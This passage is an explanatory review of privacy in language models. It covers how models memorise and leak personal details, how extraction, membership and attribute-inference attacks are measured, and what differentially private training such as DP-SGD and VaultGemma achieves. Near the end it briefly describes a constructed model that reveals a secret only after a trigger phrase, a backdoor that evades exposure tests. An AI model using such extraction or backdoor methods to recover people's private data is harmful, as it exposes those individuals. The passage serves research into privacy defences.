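Fine-tuning can also restore details that a model learned earlier but no longer outputs when prompted. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models, with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron. They then trained the models on Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on name-and-address pairs it had generated itself, without giving it any real private records, recovery of the original addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. The method still worked when the generated pairs included none of the people whose addresses the researchers wanted to recover.

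Li and colleagues also ran a control that most extraction studies lack. They applied the same fine-tuned parameters to two matched versions of a model, only one of which had trained on the target addresses. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in that version and did not rise in the other. If the fine-tuning had only taught the models to guess addresses from names, both versions should have improved.

The method worked much less well when the researchers replaced the addresses with random answers unconnected to the names. This suggests that the model must already have been trained on an address for the method to recover it, and that a regular link between name and address makes recovery easier. A card number has no such link to its owner's name, so these experiments give little reason to think that this kind of fine-tuning would recover one.

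## Location and age: details that can also be guessed

The Secret Sharer experiments tested random digits, random words, and credit card and social security numbers, but not ages or home towns. Carlini and colleagues mention guessable details only in passing, remarking that guessing one of a few dozen easily listed secrets may matter less than revealing a unique one.

A model can store someone's age for the same reasons that it stores a card number, and a tester can calculate exposure for an age because the formula requires only a list of candidates. But the Secret Sharer experiments guarded against false alarms by drawing each canary at random from a huge number of values. That protection doesn't extend to ages, which have few possible values and aren't drawn at random.

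### How little exposure can prove

If a person's age could be any of 100 equally likely values, the maximum exposure is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A model that never trained on the person's record still ranks some age first, and that age will be correct one time in 100. If a tester checks 1,000 people whose records were not in the training data, about ten will reach the maximum exposure by chance.

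| Detail | Equally likely values | Maximum exposure (bits) | Chance that an unseen value ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| Town | 30,000 | 14.9 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Age and town together | 3 million | 21.5 | 1 in 3 million |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 29.9 | 1 in 1 billion |

A single correct town can be weaker evidence of memorisation than this table suggests, because people are not spread evenly over towns. Suppose that a fifth of the people in a dataset live in one city and the rest are divided equally among the other 29,999 towns. A value with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a city resident's town carries only 2.3 bits, while anyone else's carries about 15.2. The average is 12.6 bits.

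A model that ranks the city first for everybody gives every resident an exposure of 14.9 bits, including residents it never trained on. The chance of a false alarm at the top rank is then one in five instead of one in 30,000. Exposure treats all candidates as equally likely, so for city residents it overstates the evidence of memorisation by more than 12 bits.

Age and town together also carry less than 21.5 bits, because one gives clues to the other. For example, many residents of a university town are about 20 years old. A first name can suggest both a decade of birth and a country. It can suggest the country without sharing any letters with the country's name, so the objection Luo and colleagues raised about cues in the prompt is harder to deal with here than for email addresses. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that differential privacy controls extraction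 only up to a threshold in how easily someone could guess the secret beforehand, so guessability also limits what private training can guarantee.

### Comparing models trained with and without the record

A researcher can avoid these problems by measuring the guess rate instead of assuming it. This means comparing two groups of models that differ only in whether they trained on a person's record. If both groups give the right age equally often, the record made no difference, however accurate the answers are.

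The difference between the two groups is called counterfactual memorisation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x

where M is any measure of how well a model does on x. They used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Retraining for every document would have been far too expensive, so they trained 400 models on each of three datasets and gave each model a random quarter of the roughly two million documents. Any given document was then in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and the same 400 models served for all of them.

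An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. Two nearly identical articles about share options scored less than 0.04. Models could predict these two well without training on them, because many other articles followed the same template.

Applying this test to ages or home towns requires some changes. An age is one or two tokens in a document of several hundred, so the tester should score only those tokens. The tester also has to leave out everything that states the person's age, because both groups of models can learn it from any page that remains, and the difference between them then disappears. The test also needs many people. If models without the records get 5% of ages right and models with them get 8%, and each is tested on a separate group of people, each group needs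 about 540 people before the gap is twice its standard error, the usual rough standard for ruling out chance.

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model even once for such a comparison. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only one model. They take the probability the model gives a continuation after its real opening and divide it by the continuation's average probability after many unrelated openings from the training data. If a model tends to write "John Doe" wherever a name is expected, the ratio stays low and they do not count the name as memorised. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an ordinary test would label as memorised had a low ratio.

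The ratio agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences from Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.71). It would detect a model that outputs "London" for everybody, but not one that outputs "Dublin" after an Irish name. Only the real opening contains the name, so the ratio is high even if the training data did not include the person. For guessable attributes, there is still no good replacement for comparison with a model that did not train on the record.

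### Invented biographies

Researchers can restore the missing randomness by inventing the people. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes 400 fictitious people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The ages range from 22 to 85, so a model with no information about these people should guess about six of the 400 ages correctly. The salaries are whole dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000. The researchers did not round them, so that a model could not improve its guesses by predicting that a salary ends in three zeros. One correct salary is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than one correct age, although both come from the same four-sentence biography.

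In *Hubble*, the largest experiment of this kind, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models, also called Hubble, in pairs. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus additions, including biographies of invented people. A typical biography states that Dora Sloan is from the United States and was born in Phoenix, Arizona, on 15 May 1968, and gives her university, email address and other details. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The biographies assigned 0 copies and the models trained without the additions both show how much a model can guess.

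With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover a missing detail almost every time once it had occurred 16 times. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name, and it also varied by kind of detail. Occupations, email addresses and random identifiers behaved differently from the rest, so a model may memorise one fact about a person and miss another in the same text. Training on five times as much web text, with the same number of copies, weakened memorisation.

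In a variant of the experiment, the biographies were repeated in many different wordings instead of as exact copies. When there were many repetitions, the larger model did better with varied wording than with exact copies when given only a name. Varied wording is probably closer to how a real person's home town appears in training text, where a club page, a race result and a local news story each put it differently. Tests that use identical copies may therefore underestimate how easily someone can look up a home town from a name.

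Wei and colleagues also planted conversations that reflected the speakers' invented personalities, and attached random usernames to them. Given a username, the model did hardly better than chance at choosing the matching personality from ten. When they gave it the personality instead, it chose the right username 34% of the time for conversations that occurred 64 times, where chance is 10%. So a model can sometimes draw a conclusion about someone from text it has memorised, but this one did so poorly and only in one direction.

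### Patients inside and outside the training data

Real records are harder to test because nobody assigned their contents at random. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a Llama 3 model that researchers fine-tuned on patient notes. The model's outputs contained ages and street names, and the researchers checked each one by hand against the patient's notes. A match shows that the output is true of that patient. This is fair evidence of memorisation for a street name but weaker evidence for an age, because many patients are 90-year-old women and a model may write "90-year-old woman" for a patient whose notes it has never seen.

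Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) make a comparison that can separate memorisation from guessing in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Then they tried to find out from the model whether a patient had one of six sensitive diagnoses, such as depression, HIV or a past abortion. A diagnosis is about as guessable as an attribute can be, because there are only two possible answers, and its exposure therefore can't exceed one bit.

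For each diagnosis they chose about 400 patients. Half were in the training data and half were not, and within each half about 100 had the diagnosis and 100 did not. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model's output ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 means guessing. These are the averages over the six diagnoses:

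| What the attacker puts in the prompt | Patients in the training data | Gain over patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, with name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice location | 0.739 | 0.223 |

The first three kinds of prompt revealed almost nothing that the model could not have guessed about a stranger. The last kind revealed more, especially for HIV, where the model's score was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data. Anyone who has seen an appointment reminder could write a prompt of this last kind. The experiment shows that researchers can prove memorisation even of a yes-or-no attribute by comparing enough matched people, although they could not prove it for any one patient.

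It is less clear how far an attacker could rely on the model's answer. Ronaghi and colleagues report that the model was always right when it attributed HIV to a patient in response to this prompt. But nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with about 1% in the training data. For example, a model might correctly attribute HIV to 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly attribute it to 1% of the others. Its attributions would then be right 99% of the time in a group where half the patients have HIV, but less than half the time in a group where 1% do.

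### Country, age and gender in Trustpilot reviews

Some experiments recover ages and locations without testing memorisation. Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, used reviews from the consumer website Trustpilot, along with each reviewer's gender, birth year and country. They sorted the reviewers into three age bands: under 36, 36 to 45, and over 45. "Location" meant only the country, because more precise information was often missing.

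They used an existing language model to turn each review into a list of numbers called a representation. They then trained a small classifier to predict the star rating from these numbers, and others to predict the author's gender, country and age band. The classifiers for personal details simulated an attacker who can see inside the system.

Plant and colleagues mostly report F1 scores, which combine how many of a classifier's predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, but the score for blind guessing depends on how uneven the groups are. A classifier that always picks the commonest group, with share p, scores

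p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

when each group counts in proportion to its size. For English reviews, three scores recur throughout the results: 0.375 for gender, 0.649 for country and 0.449 for age. They are what this formula gives if the commonest groups make up 53.7%, 75.5% and 59.9% of the reviews, and those are exactly the accuracies of the weakest system in the study. It had evidently learned to give the same answer every time.

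The attacker did a good deal better than guessing the most common group for gender and age, but only a little better for country. With representations from RoBERTa, a widely used model at the time, it got 80.2% of genders, 81.1% of age bands and 81.1% of countries right. Guessing the most common group would have been right for 75.5% of countries.

The study compared five ways of hiding these attributes. Gradient reversal penalises the system during training whenever the attacker's classifier does well. Cross-gradient training alters the inputs so that the system learns to cope with changes in the attribute. Local differential privacy adds random noise to the representation of each review, and metric differential privacy replaces words with others of similar meaning. The last method, CAPE, combines noise with gradient reversal. The attacker's scores below are for RoBERTa, and the final column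 gives the average score for predicting star ratings over all the English models:

| Method | Gender | Country | Age band | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.714 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.705 |
| Cross-gradient training | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.491 |
| Local differential privacy | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.600 |
| Metric differential privacy | 0.664 | 0.809 | 0.501 | 0.648 |
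| CAPE | 0.350 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.493 |

Gradient reversal looks best, since it reduced the attacker to guessing and barely lowered accuracy on star ratings. However, the attacker appears to be the same classifier the model was trained against. A new classifier trained on the finished representations might still find the attributes. The method also requires labels for every attribute it is supposed to hide.

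Replacing words lowered the scores for age and gender but made the country easier to predict with all seven English representations. Adding noise also made the country easier to predict in some cases. In a test that mixed five languages, it raised one model's country score from 0.598 to 0.860. Plant and colleagues suggest that the noise may push the clusters of different languages further apart.

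No method changed the country score for reviews in French, which stayed at about 0.985. Nearly all of these reviews came from one country, so a classifier that ignored the text and always named that country would score the same. Adding noise to the representation cannot hide a detail that an attacker can guess from the language alone.

The experiment shows inference from writing, because the attacker had access to the review. The classifier had learned from other people's labelled reviews how vocabulary and style vary with age, gender and country, and it applied this to the new text. It would have worked just as well on a new review by someone whose writing was in no training set. Plant and colleagues present this kind of leakage as partly a result of memorisation, but they did not compare models trained with and without a reviewer's text. The noise in their experiment hides the content of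 one review from a person who reads its representation, whereas the noise in differentially private training limits what a model learns from a record.

### Inferring attributes from text in the prompt

Chatbots have made this kind of inference possible without labelled examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users to test how well nine models could infer eight attributes of each user. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

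GPT-4, the best model in the test, got 86.2% of locations, 78.3% of ages and 92.7% of birthplaces right on its first guess. The birthplace figure is based on only 41 people. The researchers produced the correct answers themselves by reading the comments and searching the web, and kept only those they were fairly sure of. The percentages therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on profiles where those readers could reach a conclusion. Accuracy would presumably be lower for a typical Reddit user, who may give fewer clues.

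After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, dates, ages, names and organisations, GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest, usually because the commenter stated them outright. It fell only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest attributes, because these had depended on slang and context. A 2025 study, *Beyond PII*, likewise found that tools for removing personal details do little about indirect clues such as a unique landmark.

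Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found nothing beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. Later definitions of attribute inference leave out the training data. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the attacker takes a person's text, puts fixed instructions before and after it, and reads the model's answer.

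In a worked example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a post mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, crowds at the Mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place names point to Doha. Someone of secondary-school age in 2010, between about 12 and 17, would be 28 to 33 in 2026. A model needs to know little about the author to draw both conclusions, because it can use general knowledge about the Gulf and subtraction.

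The instructions in such tests also affect how much of the result is guessing. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to use only the texts provided, avoid stereotypes, and answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support a conclusion. It also asks separately where someone grew up and where they live now. These instructions should reduce lucky guesses, but a model's stated reason for an answer does not prove how it reached that answer, so a researcher would still want to know how often the most common answer is correct.

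### Identification by combined attributes

Several weak attributes together can identify a person, even though a correct age alone usually cannot. If the United States has roughly 330 million people and 30,000 postcodes, then 100 ages and two sexes give 6 million combinations of age, sex and postcode, or about 55 people for each. Using full birth dates instead of ages replaces the 100 values with about 35,000 likely ones, which gives 2.1 billion combinations, more than six for every person. If people were spread evenly over these combinations, about 85% would share theirs with nobody else.

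Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated from the 1990 US census that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of the population. In 2006 Philippe Golle estimated 63% from the 2000 census. Staab and colleagues cite Sweeney for a figure of about half, which applies to location, gender and birth date without a full postcode. Even the lowest of these estimates covers more than a hundred million people. However, identifying someone by name also requires a list that links names to these details, such as a voter register.

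The difference between an age and a birth date matters most here. A birth date memorised along with a postcode and sex may be enough to identify a person, although none of the three would do so alone. If a model only infers from a post that its author is "about 30, male, lives in Doha", many people still fit the description.

For the same reason, a tester who examines each attribute separately can miss memorisation that shows up in the combination. An unplanted value reaches an exposure of 4 bits about one time in 16, so that score for a person's age is weak evidence of memorisation. If the same person's town, employer and diagnosis also reach 4 bits, the chance of all four doing so by luck is 1 in 65,536. That figure holds only if the four attributes are independent and the possible values of each are equally likely. Real attributes meet neither condition, so the tester would again need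 a model trained without the record.

An attacker can also use weak attributes to obtain stronger ones. In the clinical experiment, the prompt with a name, birth date, visit date, doctor and practice location contained no medical information, but in 95.9% of cases the model responded with at least one passage copied from the patient's notes. These responses drew on 2.8 different notes on average. More than a third of the copied text was standard wording that doctors use for many patients, but the sections on medical history were mostly details specific to the patient.

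## How differentially private training works and what it did to the planted secrets

Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any one example, whatever that example contains. Weight decay and dropout, which failed to stop the small network from memorising its canary, set no such limit. The limit is a property of the training procedure, so a developer has to prove it from the way the training works, and nobody can confirm it by looking at the finished model.

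### The definition

Suppose that D is a file of financial news with one extra sentence, which gives a person's social security number, and D′ is the same file without that sentence. Training involves chance, so each file could lead to many different models. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models and every pair of files that differ in one item. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

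For example, let S be the set of models that rank the person's number first among the billion possible ones. Under the formula, the probability that training with the sentence produces such a model is at most e^ε times the probability that training without it does, plus δ, a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. If the digits are random, the probability without the sentence is one in a billion. With an ε of 1, the sentence can raise this to at most about 2.7 in a billion, plus δ. Carlini and colleagues give an ε of 1 and a δ below one divided by the number of training examples as typical choices for a strong guarantee.

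The same reasoning covers any attack on the finished model. Che and colleagues show that if someone could guess a secret with probability κ without the model, then

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

however they query it. For nine random digits, this limit is useful only while epsilon is below about 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion. Above that, the guarantee allows a model to reveal the number practically every time.

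The bound can also be written in terms of exposure. An unplanted secret reaches an exposure of x bits or more with a probability of about 2⁻ˣ, so for a planted one

Pr[exposure ≥ x] ≤ e^ε × 2⁻ˣ + δ

With an epsilon of 2, a planted canary has at most a 0.7% chance of reaching an exposure of 10, compared with 0.1% for an unplanted one.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard method is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It leaves the training text unchanged and works only on the gradients, as *LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on privacy auditing, explains. Each step goes as follows:

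1. Draw a batch at random, including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a limit C to length C, and leave the others alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to the sum, drawn separately for each parameter from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B and update the parameters as usual.

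In symbols, the update uses

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length.

An invented example shows what this does to a rare sentence. Suppose a network has two parameters. Raising parameter 1 helps it predict "per cent" after a number, a common pattern in financial news. Raising parameter 2 only makes it more likely to write a 2 after "The random number is". The batch contains 999 ordinary sentences and one canary. Each ordinary sentence pushes parameter 1 up by 0.8, and the canary pushes parameter 2 up by 12. (These are the gradients with their signs reversed, so a positive number means an increase.)

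Let C = 1 and σ = 4. Clipping leaves the ordinary sentences alone and cuts the canary's push from 12 to 1. The sums are then 799.2 and 1. Suppose the random noise happens to be −5.2 for parameter 1 and −2.7 for parameter 2. Dividing by 1,000 gives these updates, before the learning rate:

| Training | Parameter 1 (shared pattern) | Parameter 2 (canary) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 0.7992 | 0.0120 |
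| Clipping only | 0.7992 | 0.0010 |
| Clipping and noise | 0.7940 | −0.0017 |
| Clipping and the same noise, no canary in the batch | 0.7940 | −0.0027 |

The noise changed the update for the shared pattern by less than 1%, because 999 sentences contributed to it in the same direction, but it reversed the update for the canary. Someone who saw the value −0.0017 could hardly tell whether the canary was in the batch, because the canary shifts the sum by 1 and the noise typically shifts it by about 4. If the canary is equally likely to be in or out, the best possible guessing method is right about 55% of the time.

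One step therefore reveals little, but training takes many steps. Over 100 steps that include the canary, its pushes add up to 100, while the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 40. Someone who could watch all 100 steps would guess correctly about 89% of the time. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon from the noise level σ, the fraction of the data in each batch, the number of steps and the chosen delta. Random batches lower epsilon because any one sentence takes part in few steps and an attacker does not know which. The clipping limit C has no effect on epsilon because the noise is scaled in proportion to it.

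The guarantee weakens quickly as the noise shrinks. In small experiments with GPT-2, reported by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, a σ of 1 gave an epsilon of 6, a σ of 0.5 gave 30, and a σ of 0.1 gave 1,311.

### The canary in the Secret Sharer experiments

Carlini and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the same small network and financial news, with one nine-digit canary planted once. They trained seven private models for 100 epochs each, with C = 10 and a delta of 10⁻⁹. Six of them used RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and one used plain gradient descent (SGD). The last column below applies the extraction bound to their settings. It gives the highest chance that the guarantee allows of the canary ranking first:

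| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Estimated exposure | Allowed chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | 3 in a billion |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | 4 in a billion |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 1 in 5 million |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | no useful limit |
| Private, RMSProp | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 | no useful limit |
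| Private, RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 | no useful limit |
| Private, SGD | infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 | no useful limit |
| Non-private, SGD | none | 1.86 | 9.5 | no limit |
| Non-private, RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 | no limit |

The attack could extract the canary only from the last model. Every private model brought its exposure down from 31.0 to 3.6 or less.

Differentially private training raised test loss by 21% at an epsilon of 5.26 and by 44% at 0.65, compared with training without privacy. Carlini and colleagues give the increase as only 10%, but that figure is for the model with an epsilon of a billion, which has no meaningful privacy guarantee. They did not tune the settings of either optimiser, so better settings might have preserved more accuracy.

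Poor learning does not seem to explain the private models' low exposures. The non-private SGD model predicted text worse than all six private RMSProp models, yet its canary had an exposure of 9.5.

One canary is too few to establish Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that private training "fully eliminates the memorization effect". An unplanted canary reaches an exposure of 2.8 about one time in seven, so each of these low scores is compatible with no memorisation. But all seven are above 1, the median for unplanted canaries, which would happen by chance only once in 128 times if the results were independent. They may not be independent, because the models probably shared the same canary and may all have assigned its digits a slightly higher probability than average. The experiment also can't show whether exposure falls steadily as epsilon does, because the differences in exposure between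 the private models are no larger than chance would produce. A test with a hundred canaries could have settled both questions.

### Why exposure fell without a meaningful guarantee

The model trained with an epsilon of a billion had an exposure of only 2.8, even though an epsilon that large gives no meaningful guarantee. Part of the reason is that epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, calculated for the worst possible data and an attacker who can watch every training step. Someone who queries the finished model sees only the combined effect of the canary and the noise added throughout training. Carlini and colleagues note that better proofs, which make realistic assumptions such as hiding the intermediate models from the attacker, had improved guarantees by orders of magnitude without any change in the training. They also cite other measurements in which the gap between epsilon and observed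 leakage grew exponentially as epsilon became very large.

Clipping without noise also reduces memorisation, although it gives no differential privacy guarantee. Until a model has learned a canary, the canary's gradient tends to be large, so clipping can shrink it more than the gradients of ordinary text. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) tested this in speech recognition models with 300 and 600 million parameters. Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise reduced the canaries' exposure to about 1.0, the level for canaries that were not planted. Carlini and colleagues did not train a model with clipping alone, so their table cannot separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

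Noor and colleagues did separate them, using the email addresses and phone numbers that they planted in fine-tuning data. They trained each model without protection, with clipping alone, and with clipping and noise at an epsilon of 5. The last model in this table, VaultGemma, had already gone through differentially private training before they fine-tuned it:

| Model | Copies of each detail | Non-private | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
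|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

Clipping alone mostly delayed memorisation. Llama reproduced every detail planted fifty times, and Gemma 3 reproduced more details with clipping than without it. When the researchers also added noise, the four models reproduced none of the details in 9,600 attempts. The models also reproduced none when the researchers generated ten random answers for each detail, or retrained the models with epsilons of 3 and 8 on some of the repetition levels. The result from the speech models therefore does not hold for text in general.

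The protected models also learned less of everything else. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, clipping and noise reduced Llama's accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% and VaultGemma's from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of epochs throughout, which makes the comparison fair but probably isn't how a developer would set up private training. Some of the protection may come from poor learning. Gemma 2, which still scored 73.8% on this task, is better evidence that a private model can be useful and also withstand this attack.

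Experiments by Ramesh and colleagues also suggest that noise can block rare details even when epsilon is large. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, it learned facts that occurred once per epoch. With an epsilon of 30, a guarantee too weak to limit the extraction of nine random digits, it needed 60 occurrences per epoch to learn a fact. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even at 60 occurrences. They used only five facts for each frequency, so the thresholds are rough, but the result fits the low exposures in the Secret Sharer table.

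### Why a low measurement is not a proof

The tests behind these results can miss leakage, so the results don't establish that a little noise is enough or that the size of epsilon hardly matters. In *Advancing Differential Privacy*, Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) point out that simulated attacks give only a lower bound on what a system reveals, as exposure does. They also write that many large deployments have ended up with settings that provide "little if any meaningful privacy".

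Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, show that the choice of attack can greatly change how much a model appears to leak. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model, and tried to tell its training examples from others. As in the test on patients' diagnoses, the score is AUROC, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At an epsilon of 8, on two datasets unlike Pythia's original training text, a simpler attack scored 0.51 on average. A stronger attack, which compares the model with another fine-tuned on different examples from the same source, scored 0.73. A developer who ran only the simpler attack would have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing.

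However, the score of 0.73 may overstate the leakage. At an epsilon of 0.1, the stronger attack averaged 0.61, but a valid guarantee of that strength should limit the score to about 0.525, ignoring delta and sampling error. Either the guarantee failed or something other than leakage raised the score, such as a difference between the two groups of examples or the way the researchers trained the comparison model.

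Exposure can miss a memorised secret because it depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the secret in its original context. Che and colleagues construct a model that behaves in that context exactly as if it had never trained on the secret, but writes the secret out after a special trigger phrase. Every test based on the text's own probabilities, including exposure, would miss this. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, since building one requires control over the training. Exposure also only moderately predicts which details an ordinary model will reproduce. In the models that Noor and colleagues trained without noise, a detail that the model reproduced had a higher exposure than one it did not reproduce only 69% of the time.

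The formal guarantee covers all of these attacks, including ones not yet invented. Two models, one with an epsilon of 2 and the other with an epsilon of a billion, may score the same on every available test, but only the first has a limit on what a better test could find.

The guarantee depends on correct software. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's open-source library for private training, warns that a correct implementation must closely coordinate parts of the program that existing training software often keeps separate. Mistakes are therefore easy to make and hard to find, although audits with planted canaries can catch some of them.

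### VaultGemma

For several years, developers applied differential privacy mainly to small models or to fine-tuning. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, after using DP-SGD for all of its initial training. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a detail that occurs in several sequences.

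The training data contained 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. An average batch had about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's processors. By these figures, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data.

The batches are large because DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a sum of gradients however many examples it contains, so the noise matters less in a larger batch. The total noise grows with the size of the model, because every parameter gets its own. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, so for a billion parameters the length of the noise vector was about 19,000 times the clipping limit. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be at most 518,000 times the limit, and is much shorter when the gradients point in different directions. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and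 McKenna (2025) therefore advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They looked for exact copies and for near copies with up to 10% of the text changed, and found neither. All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which were trained without differential privacy, showed some memorisation.

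The test sampled a million of roughly 13 billion sequences, so if the model had memorised one sequence in ten million, more than a thousand in all, the test would most likely have found none. It would also miss a model that reproduces a phone number but rewords the text around it. The formal guarantee covers these cases for random secrets. If nine random digits occur in a single sequence, an attacker with one guess has at most about a 7.5 in a billion chance of recovering them from VaultGemma, compared with one in a billion without the model. Sinha and McKenna write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. That is reasonable for a random number but much less so for a detail that people can often guess, because the guarantee still allows the chance of a correct guess to rise up to sevenfold.

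The cost in accuracy was large. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
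| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It did worse than GPT-2 on two of these five tests and only slightly better on two others. Compared with Gemma 3, its largest relative loss was in general knowledge, as one would expect if private training mostly removes facts that occur rarely. Privacy does not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used the older architecture and data of Gemma 2.

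Ramesh and colleagues found a similar drop when they asked the models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. For science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it came out before anyone had written those articles. The private model made up facts in place of those it had failed to learn. Average loss can hide this problem. When the researchers fine-tuned another model privately, it often predicted the text of the science articles better than the non-private version but stated fewer correct facts. The test losses in the Secret Sharer table may therefore understate how much private training worsens a model.

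Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card described VaultGemma at its release as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. Researchers still used it as their example in 2026, including Ramesh and colleagues in September and Noor and colleagues in November. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the only privately pretrained model it names is VaultGemma. Sinha's conference talk in June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, also concentrated on fine-tuning, with the aim of helping companies do it on their own data.

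Private fine-tuning costs much less than private training from the start, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, not a phone number that the model memorised earlier from the web. Private initial training also does not protect data that a developer adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy, it reproduced 6.3% of the contact details they had planted twenty times and 45.8% of those planted fifty times.

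## Which personal details a differentially private model still keeps

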